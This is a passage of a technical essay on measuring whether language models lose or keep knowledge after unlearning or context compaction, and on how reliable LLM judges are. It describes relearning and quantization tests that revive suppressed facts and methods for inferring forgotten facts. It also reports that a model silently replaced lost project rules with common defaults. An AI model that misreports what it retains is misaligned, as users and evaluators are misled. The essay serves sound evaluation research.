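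More questions about the same summary wouldn't show how much other summaries lose. The test used a single random seed, which fixes the random choices in the experiment. The result is also hard to reconcile with the summary's length. Forty per cent of 2,000 facts is 800 facts, so 3,000 characters leave fewer than four for each fact, which isn't enough for a compound, a target and a value.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests, however, that the true loss may well be greater than 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly when the text was compressed to half its length, and none when it was compressed by a factor of 5, 10 or 20. The pharmacology test compressed the text by a factor of almost 37, so it should have lost more.

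Models don't always indicate that information is missing. In another of the paper's experiments, a long conversation containing 20 project rules was summarised three times. Over five runs, an average of 46% of the rules survived. Where a rule had disappeared, the model used a common default, such as three retries instead of the seven the project required. The losses were visible because all 20 rules differed from the usual defaults. If a rule had matched the default, the model could have lost it and still answered correctly.

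### Knowledge that comes back

A model can store a fact and still be unable to produce it. *Facts as First Class Objects* gives the example of Titans, a memory system that stores facts by adjusting its weights. Titans memorised every fact in training, but later it completed only 0% to 40% of them in free answers, depending on how many it had stored. When it chose from a list, it got 45% to 85% right. Some of those choices may have been guesses, but an evaluator who asked only for free answers could have concluded that the facts had never been stored.

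The usual way to check an unlearned model is relearning, in which the evaluator trains the model a little further and asks again. Singh and colleagues trained on 200 questions and answers about subjects such as geography and sport, none of them from the forget or retain set. This training can't teach a model who was executed in Salem, so if the model can give a name again afterwards, the name must have been in the weights already. In a harder test, they trained on the retain questions, which are closer to the forgotten topics. The table gives worst-case scores on the forget set in per cent. GradDiff trains the model away from the forget answers and towards the retain answers.

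| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| RMU, 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff seemed to have removed nearly everything, but about half of the facts came back after training on unrelated material. Errors by the judge could explain some of this recovery. Before relearning, GradDiff's output was often repeated fragments, which are easy to reject, and further training may have replaced them with fluent wrong answers. To explain the whole recovery, though, the judge would have had to accept about 2.3% of wrong answers, even if its errors were fully independent.

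Singh and colleagues also retrained the JensUn model on two of the forget set's five topics and tested it on the other three. It recovered 3 of 60 facts after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. They also tested the model with its weights stored at lower precision, which earlier research had found could revive unlearned knowledge. It scored 0% at both precisions they tried.

If a fact returns after unrelated training in a relearning test, the model had only suppressed it. If it doesn't return, the fact may be gone, or longer or different training might still bring it back. For example, with JensUn after 200 steps, training on unrelated facts revived only 3%, while training on the retain set revived 23%.

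Ataee and Triantafillou instead measure how strongly a model's prediction error on a text responds to changes in each weight, and compare the pattern before and after unlearning. In one Llama model, three of twelve unlearning methods changed this pattern by less than 1.5% on every group of texts measured. If such a model stopped giving the targeted facts, it would be reasonable to suspect that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that even a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

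### Facts that can be inferred from other facts

Even if a model no longer gives a fact, someone may be able to work it out from the model's other answers. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost the knowledge that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model's answers still include the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, the lost fact is easy to infer.

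Their test looks for such routes. A program starts from the subject of the forgotten fact and asks the unlearned model about related people, places and organisations from the YAGO3-10 database. It keeps the statements that the model affirms with enough confidence and searches them for chains of up to three steps that lead to the object of the forgotten fact. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives these statements with their entropies and rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the fact. A score of 3 or more means one can reasonably infer the fact from them. The judge must treat every statement as true and use no outside knowledge.

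Wei and colleagues then calculate how far unlearning has reduced the score:

effectiveness = average of (score before − score after) / score before

If the score falls from 5 to 4, the effectiveness for that fact is 0.2. Effectiveness is calculated once from the target fact alone and once with the related statements. For a Llama model unlearned with one version of NPO, a method based on preference training, it was 0.690 for the fact alone and 0.585 with the related statements. In most settings, including the related statements lowered effectiveness by at least a fifth. Some of these relative drops are small in absolute terms. A fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%, although the method had hardly worked even when judged on the fact alone.

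High effectiveness can again be a result of damage. One method reached an effectiveness of 0.904 on the Llama model even with related statements, but only 17.5% of the model's replies about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Unlearning had disrupted so much else that the model had little left to infer from.

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues took 50 facts and hid random parts of the supporting statements, so that some facts would be easier to infer than others. The judge rated each case three times, and three PhD students rated it using the same instructions. Wei and colleagues report that the judge's average ratings correlated strongly with the students', and they show both in a scatter plot.

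The disagreements suggest that the human ratings aren't a perfect standard for this task. In one case, the fact to be inferred was that Gmina Cybinka, a Polish municipality, lies in Słubice County. This exact fact was among the 47 statements that the raters received. The judge found it and gave a 5, but the human rater overlooked it and gave a 0.

In another case, the question was whether Mooresville lies in Iredell County, North Carolina. The human gave a rating of 4 and the judge gave a 1. The human had found a chain in which Mooresville lies in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County lies in Pineville, and Pineville lies in Iredell County. A county can't lie inside one of its own towns, but under the instructions every statement counts as true. The judge had missed a valid chain, though the chain relied on the tested model's mistakes.

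The judge can also infer more than the evidence supports. Wei and colleagues report that it could still infer that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto from statements that the firm is known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These statements are a good hint, but a property company can own buildings by many architects.

A judge's own knowledge of who designed the building may lead it to give such a hint too much weight. Wei and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 50 facts and found no use of outside knowledge, but explanations might not reveal this influence. A better control would be to include false facts with equally plausible chains and see whether the judge scores them lower.

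In this test, the judge rather than the tested model puts the statements together. A high score therefore shows that a capable reader could reconstruct the fact, not that the model can still state it. This hardly matters for private information, which is exposed either way, but it matters a great deal for knowledge that users need. A user who asks a direct question and gets a wrong answer isn't helped if a stronger model could have pieced together the right one.

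## How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge's reliability by having people grade some of the same answers and comparing the verdicts. They often report the result as a single number, such as "98% agreement". How much that number means depends on which answers were sampled and what the people saw before grading.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, compared a judge with one person on 100 answers:

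| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 53 | 1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 1 | 45 |

The two agreed on 53 + 45 = 98 answers, or 98%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who flip coins agree half the time, and two who reject nearly everything agree nearly always, even if neither of them reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

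Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. In the example, both graders accept 54% of the answers, so by chance they would both accept 0.54 × 0.54 of them and both reject 0.46 × 0.46, which gives a p_e of 0.503. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503), or 0.96. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

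### Kappa when right answers are rare

If a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones (a = r = 2%), it will agree with a careful person on 98% of answers, whatever the mix of right and wrong.

Suppose a judge grades 98% of right answers and 98% of wrong answers correctly. If 5,000 of 10,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 4,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 2% of the accepted answers are wrong and kappa is 0.96. If only 200 of the 10,000 are right, it accepts 196 right answers and 196 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. Agreement is still 98%, but chance alone would produce 94%, so kappa falls to 0.65.

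| Share of answers that are right | Agreement | Kappa | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0.96 | 2% |
| 10% | 98% | 0.90 | 16% |
| 2% | 98% | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 0.32 | 80% |

When 2% of answers are right, a program that marks every answer wrong without reading it also reaches 98% agreement, but its kappa is 0. Percent agreement alone doesn't show whether the judge in the table is any better than that program.

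Strong unlearning makes right answers rare on the forget set. If the share of right answers falls from 76% to 2%, kappa will fall from 0.95 to 0.65, even though the judge's rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones haven't changed. An evaluator who checked the judge on the original model's answers, or on a balanced sample, will therefore have a high kappa that doesn't apply to the unlearned model. If the judge then accepts about 4% of the unlearned model's answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, and the model appears to have kept twice as much knowledge as it did.

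The reverse happens on a retain set. If a gentle change to the model leaves 98% of its answers right, half of the answers that this judge rejects will be right, so half of the apparent damage won't be real.

Kappa is also hard to estimate when right answers are rare. A random sample of 100 answers will contain two right ones on average, and about 13% of samples will contain none. If the sample has two and the judge makes no mistakes, kappa is 1. If the judge rejects one of the two, kappa drops to 0.66. A kappa is of little use unless the researchers also report how many right and wrong answers were in the sample.

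### Two checks of yes-or-no verdicts

Singh and colleagues checked their judge on 360 answers to randomly chosen forget-set questions, covering all the unlearning methods in their main comparison. Six people saw the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was correct. All six agreed with each other on 96.7% of the answers, and pairs of them agreed 97.8% of the time on average.

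Both percentages measure agreement among the six people, so they would be just as high if all six had rejected the judge's verdicts. Singh and colleagues compare the people with the judge separately, in a table of right and wrong verdicts like the one above, and describe judge and people as well aligned.

The two percentages are also slightly inconsistent. When six people answer a yes-or-no question, at most 9 of the 15 possible pairs can disagree, which happens when the group splits evenly. So if people disagreed about only 3.3% of the answers, the average agreement between pairs should be at least 98.0%. The discrepancy is tiny, and a few missing labels or an "unsure" option could explain it.

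A bigger weakness is that the people saw the judge's verdict before they decided. Someone who reads "yes" beside a plausible answer may accept it without checking, especially after dozens of correct verdicts. Because all six saw the same verdict, it could also have raised their agreement with one another. The effect is probably small for plain refusals and larger for borderline answers, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

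Singh and colleagues also compare the judge and ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, with human verdicts on 360 queries, and find that the judge agrees with them much more closely. If these are the verdicts people gave after seeing the judge's decisions, the comparison favours the judge, and its lead over ROUGE-L may be smaller than it looks.

Xie and colleagues avoided this problem. They study agents that store facts about a user in an external memory, and test whether the agents forget a fact when the user asks them to. Each of their 50 invented dialogues has two versions, one with the requests to forget and one with small talk in their place. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could give that fact after the version without the request. An answer to a question about a deleted fact counts as correct if the system says the information is unavailable and doesn't reveal it.

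The human annotator saw the question, the grading rules, the reference, the system's answer and the relevant parts of the dialogue, but did not see the judge's verdict until after recording a score. The kappa of 0.96 is therefore better evidence of agreement with the judge than the percentages from the six people.

The human judgments come from one annotator, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The sample is also small. Of the 54 answers the judge accepted, the annotator considered one incorrect, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.3% to 10%. Of the 46 it rejected, the annotator considered one correct, with an interval from about 0.4% to 11%.

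Xie and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. Their sample covers both kinds of verdict well, but it doesn't measure a and r for the whole test, where the balance can be very different. For example, the memory system Mem0 succeeded on only 8.5% of the direct questions about deleted facts when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

Suppose the judge accepts 500 of 10,000 answers, and the error shares from the sample still hold. About 491 of the accepted answers will be right. But if 1 in 46 of the 9,500 rejected answers is also right, the judge will have wrongly rejected about 207. That is about 30% of all right answers, even though the judge agreed with the annotator on 98% of the sample. The error shares may well change with the mix of answers, but a balanced sample can't show whether they do.

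Errors also add up when a test combines many verdicts. Xie and colleagues count a request as passed only if the system correctly answers every question about it, along with three questions about facts it should have kept. That is about fifteen questions per request on average. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of right answers and its errors were independent, a flawless system would still fail 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%, of the requests. Errors at that rate would make a very good system look much worse than it is, but they can't explain why no tested system passed more than 1.5% of the requests.

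### A high correlation with a reversed ranking

Some judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested models that process images as well as text. They invented 1,000 people, each with a computer-generated face and details such as a birthplace and salary, and trained models to learn these details and then forget some.

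One study uses Qwen-Plus as the judge and has it give two scores from 0 to 10. The Fact Score measures how well an answer matches the reference, and the Meaningful Score measures whether the answer is readable and coherent, even if it is false or a refusal. Five experts also scored 1,080 items, and the correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.948.

This is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not whether they match. A judge that scored every answer exactly two points lower than the experts would have a perfect correlation of 1. The correlation can also be high when the judge makes some serious errors. In the examples Zeng and colleagues print, most Fact Scores are either 0 or 10. If all scores were 0 or 10, in equal numbers, a correlation of 0.948 would mean that the judge and the experts gave opposite scores to about 1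 answer in 38.

The experts' average Fact Scores were a little higher than the judge's. For Model Tailor, one of the methods tested, the experts gave 3.763 on the forget set, compared with the judge's 3.533, and 4.326 on the retain set, compared with 4.052. The model therefore appears to have forgotten slightly more and retained slightly less when the judge scores it. The difference between the two sets is similar for both graders, at 0.52 points for the judge and 0.56 for the experts.

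The Meaningful Scores are more troubling. SMFA is the unlearning method that Zeng and colleagues propose.

| Questions | Model Tailor, judge | Model Tailor, experts | SMFA, judge | SMFA, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 9.200 | 9.941 | 9.430 | 9.711 |
| Retain set | 9.319 | 9.948 | 9.430 | 9.822 |

The judge rated SMFA's answers as more coherent than Model Tailor's on both sets, while the experts preferred Model Tailor's on both. The differences are small and could be due to chance. But Zeng and colleagues use the judge's scores to argue that SMFA's output is among the best, and their own experts' ratings don't support placing it above Model Tailor's.

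The sample may also be smaller than it sounds. All the averages in the table are consistent with 135 whole-number scores each, and eight groups of 135 make 1,080. The "items" are therefore probably single scores, two for each of 540 answers. Each item also seems to have received one human score, either from one expert or agreed on by the experts, because averaging five separate scores would usually give other decimals. Zeng and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with one another or whether they could see the judge's scores.

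The human check covers only Model Tailor and SMFA, which both produce fluent answers. Zeng and colleagues also test gradient-based methods that reduce a model's output to strings of repeated words, but the human check leaves these out, so it can't confirm that the judge recognises damaged output as people do.

### Averages that match because the errors cancel

In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) also study models that process images and text, but they make the models unlearn four groups of topics, A to D, one after another. After each step, they check how well the model still declines to answer questions about the groups already unlearned. For example, they test group A again after the model has unlearned B, C and D.

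The judge, GPT-4o, scores how well the model refuses. It gives 2 points for a sensible reply that reveals nothing, 1 point for a reply that is partly flawed or leaks something, and 0 points for a correct answer or for nonsense. Li and colleagues call the result forget quality and report it on a scale from 0 to 1. A low value doesn't show that knowledge remains, because the model may be producing nonsense.

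For the human comparison, they used the results of gradient ascent on LLaVA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Two doctoral students in computer science graded the answers using the same instructions as the judge, and settled every disagreement by discussion. The averages were:

| Group tested | Last group unlearned | Judge | People | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.380 | 0.450 | −0.070 |
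| A | B | 0.195 | 0.255 | −0.060 |
| A | C | 0.035 | 0.015 | +0.020 |
| A | D | 0.010 | 0.000 | +0.010 |
| B | B | 0.220 | 0.205 | +0.015 |
| B | C | 0.130 | 0.155 | −0.025 |
| B | D | 0.070 | 0.010 | +0.060 |
| C | C | 0.185 | 0.180 | +0.005 |
| C | D | 0.075 | 0.050 | +0.025 |
| D | D | 0.060 | 0.050 | +0.010 |
| Mean | | 0.136 | 0.137 | −0.001 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly consistent with people. The two means are almost equal, and the correlation across the ten pairs is 0.98. But the means are close only because the errors cancel out. On average, the judge's value differs from the people's by 0.030, more than a fifth of the mean.

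The judge gave lower scores than people did in the two cases where people found the most good refusals (0.380 against 0.450 and 0.195 against 0.255), and higher scores in all five cases where the people's average was 0.050 or less. For the values in between, the differences go in both directions. A straight line fitted to the ten pairs has a slope of 0.77, so the judge's score rises by only about 0.08 when the people's score rises by 0.10. The judge's scores therefore cover a narrower range, as they would if it made errors in both directions.

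The judge's narrower range matters because the test is meant to measure change. On group A, forget quality fell by 0.450 between the first and last steps in the people's scores, but by only 0.370 in the judge's. The difference is larger for group B, when the model went on to unlearn group D. By the people's scores for forget quality, the model lost 94% of its ability to refuse properly (from 0.155 to 0.010), compared with 46% by the judge's (from 0.130 to 0.070).

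Ten averages from one model and one unlearning method can't establish how this judge behaves in general. Several of them describe the same group at different times, so they aren't independent. Part of the pattern at the low end was unavoidable, because the judge can't score below the people's average when that average is 0.000. Averages over whole groups hide errors on single answers, and kappa can't be calculated from them. Because the students settled their disagreements by discussion, the averages don't show how often two people grading separately would have differed.

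The instructions may have caused some of the errors. They list gibberish as a reason to give 1 point and also as a reason to give 0. A reply that starts as a refusal and ends by repeating "I'm I'm" deserves 1 point under the first rule and perhaps 0 under the second. Models damaged by gradient ascent often produce such replies, so two careful graders could reach different averages even if neither misread an answer.

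Li and colleagues use a second score for retained knowledge, in which GPT-4o rates whether an answer is correct. The prompt contains no reference answer, which makes the judge's task harder. The human check covers only the refusal score, so it provides no evidence about how well GPT-4o agrees with people on retained knowledge.

### What the samples leave untested

The other checks have the same gap. Singh and colleagues drew all their answers from the forget set. In the test by Xie and colleagues, only 150 of the 1,742 questions concern facts that nobody asked the system to forget, so a sample of 100 with the same proportions would include about nine of them. Only Zeng and colleagues clearly compared a judge with people on a substantial number of retain questions. There is therefore less evidence on how well judges assess whether a model still has the knowledge it needs than on how well they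 assess forgetting.

The answers were also mostly short. A typical reference answer is a name, a date or a work schedule, which the judge can usually compare easily with the model's answer. Checking a summary after context compaction is harder. If a user told an agent not to delete any emails without approval, and the summary mentions that the user "wants to review deletions", the judge has to decide whether the summary preserves the instruction. High agreement on facts such as birthplaces is weak evidence that judges and people would agree on decisions like this.

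Many of the wrong answers must also have been easy to grade. In the test by Xie and colleagues, one system failed 81 times to give facts it should have kept, and 66 of those failures were a blanket "I don't have that information." Suppose 90% of the wrong answers in a sample are such refusals and the other 10% are fluent near misses, and that the judge grades every refusal correctly but accepts a fifth of the near misses. Its overall rate of false acceptance is then 2%. If a different training method leaves the model confidently giving nearly right dates and names instead of refusing, the rate could rise towards 20%, and the 2% measured on the old sample would no longer apply.

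When labels are finer, a judge's agreement with people needs to be checked separately at each boundary between labels. In one set of models tested by Skow and colleagues, about 23% of the answers leaked only part of the forgotten facts. The answer "Kuwait City" clearly discloses the birthplace Kuwait City in full, but two people could reasonably disagree about whether "somewhere in the Gulf" partly discloses it. A judge could match people almost perfectly on full leaks and still be unreliable on partial ones, so a single kappa shouldn't be used for both.

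A judge that works well in English may also miss a correct answer in a less common language because a person's name is spelled differently. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers check whether a judge is reliable in a language before using it, and document which people they compare it with and what population those people represent. Documenting this is useful even for English. For example, two doctoral students who specialise in unlearning will recognise a collapsed model at once, but they may be less accurate than the judge on the history or medicine in the questions.

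Human raters also make mistakes. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the judge found a fact that a human rater had overlooked. When a judge and a person disagree, someone should recheck the answer before counting the disagreement as the judge's error. Xie and colleagues used only one annotator, so they had no second human opinion to prompt such a check.

None of these samples is large enough to confirm very low error rates. If a judge grades n wrong answers and accepts none, the 95% upper limit for its false acceptance rate is roughly 3/n. Worst-case scoring with 30 responses per fact requires a false acceptance rate of about 0.1% to keep false reports of remaining knowledge rare. Showing that a judge is this accurate would take about 3,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances. The 46 answers that Xie and colleagues' annotator marked incorrect and the 360 answers of Singh and colleagues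 are far too few.

### How often researchers check their judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers have adopted language model judges faster than they have examined them. Drawing on measurement theory from the social sciences, they question four common assumptions: that judges can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale well, and that they are cost-effective. They distinguish reliability from validity. A judge is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, and valid if they measure what the evaluator wants to know. Even if GPT-4o scored refusals with perfect consistency in the test by Li and colleagues, its scores wouldn't show whether a model that writes gibberish has lost the facts.

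*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), an analysis of how researchers evaluated generated text between 2020 and 2025, uses a language model to check whether papers with both a judge and human graders explicitly compare the two. The model also extracts the number of human graders and their agreement with the judge. Its instructions distinguish papers that compare verdicts from papers in which the judge and the people graded different outputs. This matters because a paper can include human grading without providing any evidence about its judge.

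The percentage from such a count also depends on which papers it includes. Suppose 1,000 papers use a judge, 300 of them also use human graders, and 75 of those 300 compare the judge's grades with the human ones. That is 25% of the papers with both kinds of grading, but 7.5% of all papers that use a judge.

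## How far judges disagree with each other

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* found that, overall, fewer than 8% of studies with a language model judge explicitly checked it against human verdicts, as reported by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. A cheaper check is to have a second language model grade the same answers. Where the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, so an evaluator can detect some errors without knowing the right verdict, but not errors that both judges make.

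### Sixty judge designs and 600 answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its design. They built 60 judges by combining ten language models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works out before it replies). Each judge graded the same 600 answers, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions on many subjects. The judge saw the question, the answer and the reference answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

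The judges graded 96.5% of the answers correctly on average, ranging from 92.7% for the worst design to 98.3% for the best. All 60 judges gave the same verdict on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. The remaining 47 answers, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call ambiguous, account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors, or 79%.

Two judge designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, about 25 of the 600, and on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones. Changing only the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning effort altered 2.0%, although effort had almost no effect on accuracy. Some of these differences may be random variation that would also appear if the same judge graded an answer twice. They still matter when an evaluator looks for lost knowledge question by question. If the judge ran at default effort before the tested model was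 changed and at low effort afterward, about 12 of 600 verdicts would differ even if the model's answers were identical.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

The prompts had a much larger effect on the kind of error. The leniency rate, which is the share of errors that were false acceptances, was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

Suppose a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts, which is about the average in this study and means it is 96.5% accurate. If 17 of the errors are false acceptances and 4 are false rejections, it overcounts right answers by 13, so the measured score is 2.2 percentage points too high. If 11 are false acceptances and 10 are false rejections, the score is only 0.2 points too high.

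The published totals give almost the same result. The numbers of false acceptances and rejections below follow from the error counts and leniency rates.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency rate | Shift in measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | +2.1 points |
| More detail and four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | +1.5 points |
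| Detailed rules, steps and 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | +0.2 points |

Each row covers 12,000 verdicts. With the longest prompt, the judges made 81 fewer false acceptances than with the shortest, but 150 more false rejections. The leniency rate therefore fell mainly because the judges rejected more right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra is an extreme case. It made 22 false acceptances with each prompt, but its false rejections rose from 9 to 56, so its leniency rate fell from 71.0% to 28.2%.

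The false acceptance rate a is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of wrong answers, so a low leniency rate doesn't mean that a judge accepts only a small share of the wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 1,200 verdicts with each prompt. With 22 false acceptances, a would be 3.7% if half of the answers were wrong and 7.3% if only a quarter were.

The longest prompt also changes the task by telling the judge to check the reasoning and to fail the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. An answer with the right result but a faulty derivation could therefore pass under the shortest prompt and fail under the longest, with both judges following their instructions. In a test of lost knowledge, a model might correctly say that the Challenger flew for 73 seconds but give a wrong explanation of the accident. A judge using the longest prompt could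 then record the flight time as lost. The experiment can't separate the effect of prompt length from that of the stricter criterion.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On average, the leniency rates of two models differed by 23.2 percentage points. The next table gives the errors of each model in about 3,600 verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Shift in measured score |
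|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 105 | 16 | +2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | +2.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 71 | 21 | +1.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 75 | 33 | +1.2 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.1% | 66 | 39 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | +0.6 points |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | −0.3 points |
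| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | −0.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

The two Claude models made 133 errors each, but the score from Sonnet 5 would be 1.5 points higher than the score from Haiku 4.5. Suppose an evaluator used Gemini 3.7 Flash before a change and GPT-5.6 Terra after it. The tested model would seem to have lost 6.4 points even if its answers had stayed exactly the same. (The leniency of Gemini 3.7 Flash may be a special case, because another Gemini model had written the answers.)

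Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, since these hardly reduce accuracy. They also advise evaluators to look at the direction of errors. These two recommendations conflict when the goal is to measure knowledge, because the minimal prompt inflated the score most.

### Truth labels from the judges themselves

The study's main weakness is how it decides which verdicts are right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed, and settled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. The judges under test therefore supplied 553 of the 600 truth labels (92%).

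By definition, no judge could be wrong on the 429 unanimous answers. If all 60 designs had misjudged 5% of these, about 21 answers, the average judge would have made 42 errors instead of 21, and its accuracy would have been 93%.

The rule can also count correct grades as errors. Each model accounts for six of the 60 designs. Suppose one model correctly marked an answer wrong in all six of its designs, while every other model marked it right. The other 54 designs would make up exactly 90% of the total, so the study would record six errors for the model that was correct.

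Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that these labels weaken their findings on accuracy. The leniency rates depend on the same labels, and most of the errors they are based on come from the 47 answers labelled by hand. Because the judges were divided on those answers, changing a single label would turn many errors into correct verdicts and vice versa. The disagreement rates are more reliable because they only compare the judges' verdicts with one another.

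### Second judges in studies of lost knowledge

Maccoby and Wang used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their main judge and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 100 of the same responses with the same prompts. The judges labeled each final answer as a leak, hallucination, refusal or collapse, and agreed on 94 of the 100, with a kappa of 0.907. They also scored reasoning traces from 0 to 1. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.963 and differed by 0.077 on average.

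The mix of responses made it easier for the judges to agree on labels. Maccoby and Wang drew the responses evenly from six methods, so about 33 came from R²MU and REDaCT combined. REDaCT, which they propose, detects leaks in the model's output and steers the model towards a refusal. On this forget set, almost all of R²MU's responses were collapses and all of REDaCT's were refusals, both of which are easy to recognise. If the two judges agreed on all 33, they disagreed on 6 of the other 67, or 9%.

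A rank correlation only compares how two judges order the traces, so the average difference between their scores is also useful. A difference of 0.077 is small compared with the gap between REDaCT, which scored 0.983 for forgetting in traces, and gradient ascent, which scored 0.302. But it is several times the gap between REDaCT and R²MU, which scored 0.999. Random differences between judges would largely cancel out over the 400 prompts in this forget set, but a judge that was slightly stricter with readable text than with gibberish could enlarge, shrink or reverse the gap between REDaCT and R²MU.

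Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, compared three judges. They propose a method for choosing which texts a model should unlearn and which it should keep. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored the unlearned models' answers from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, and GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 graded a subset again. Cohen's kappa is designed for two graders, so Bushipaka and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders and for numerical scores:

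α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and D_e is the disagreement expected between scores picked at random from all answers. For numerical scores, disagreement is commonly the squared difference between two scores. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Questions | Dimension | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Answer leakage | 0.66 |
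| Forget set | Deviation quality | 0.45 |
| Forget set | Response coherence | 0.73 |
| Test set of other questions | Answer preservation | 0.91 |
| Test set of other questions | Coherence and correctness | 0.89 |
| Test set of other questions | Semantic quality | 0.86 |

An alpha of 0.45 means that the judges' disagreement about the same answer was 55% as large as expected by chance. For answer preservation, it was only 9% of the chance level. The judges agreed most about whether a model had kept what it needed, which is also the question with the fewest human checks.

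Bushipaka and colleagues describe the agreement as strong on every dimension except deviation quality, which is generous for answer leakage. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggests requiring an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepting values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. The alpha for leakage is just below 0.667, and leakage is the dimension that bears most directly on whether a model has lost a fact.

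This may be partly because the answers were too similar, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. Suppose the average squared difference between two judges' scores is 1. If the scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the squared difference expected by chance is 16.5, and alpha is 0.94. If the scores are all 8, 9 or 10 in equal numbers, the expected difference is 1.33, and alpha falls to 0.25, although the judges' scores are just as close as before. Scores are likely to bunch like this when unlearning succeeds.

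Judges that give different scores can still agree about which method is better. All three judges favoured GRACE over RASLIK, an earlier selection method, on five of the six dimensions.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 decide whether a summary still contained a user's instruction. They report that its yes-or-no verdicts were consistent with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and a human annotator.

The experiments also include a case where the right verdict is obvious. The compaction method Recent-5 keeps only the last five turns of a record, so it always cut the instruction, which was in the first user turn of a record of about 100,000 tokens. The judge marked the instruction as present in at most 0.4% of cases. It therefore seems to make very few false acceptances when the remaining text is unrelated to the instruction. Summaries that keep a weakened version of an instruction are a harder test.

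### Why judges agree on some labels and not on others

Bushipaka and colleagues read the answers on which their judges disagreed about deviation quality, a dimension that rewards an answer for differing from the original one. Some judges scored meaningless repetition high because it revealed nothing correct, while others scored it low as an invalid way to deviate. As in *MLUBench*, the instructions don't specify how to score gibberish, so a more capable judge would still have to choose between these readings.

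Maccoby and Wang settle many such cases in their prompt. They list the four labels in the order leak, hallucination, collapse, refusal, and the judge must choose the first one that fits any part of the response. If a model leaks a fact and then starts repeating itself, the response counts as a leak. Part of a name or date also counts as a leak, but repeating a name from the question does not. A specific claim that starts with "maybe" is a leak or a hallucination, never a refusal. The judge must also copy out the leaked words, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

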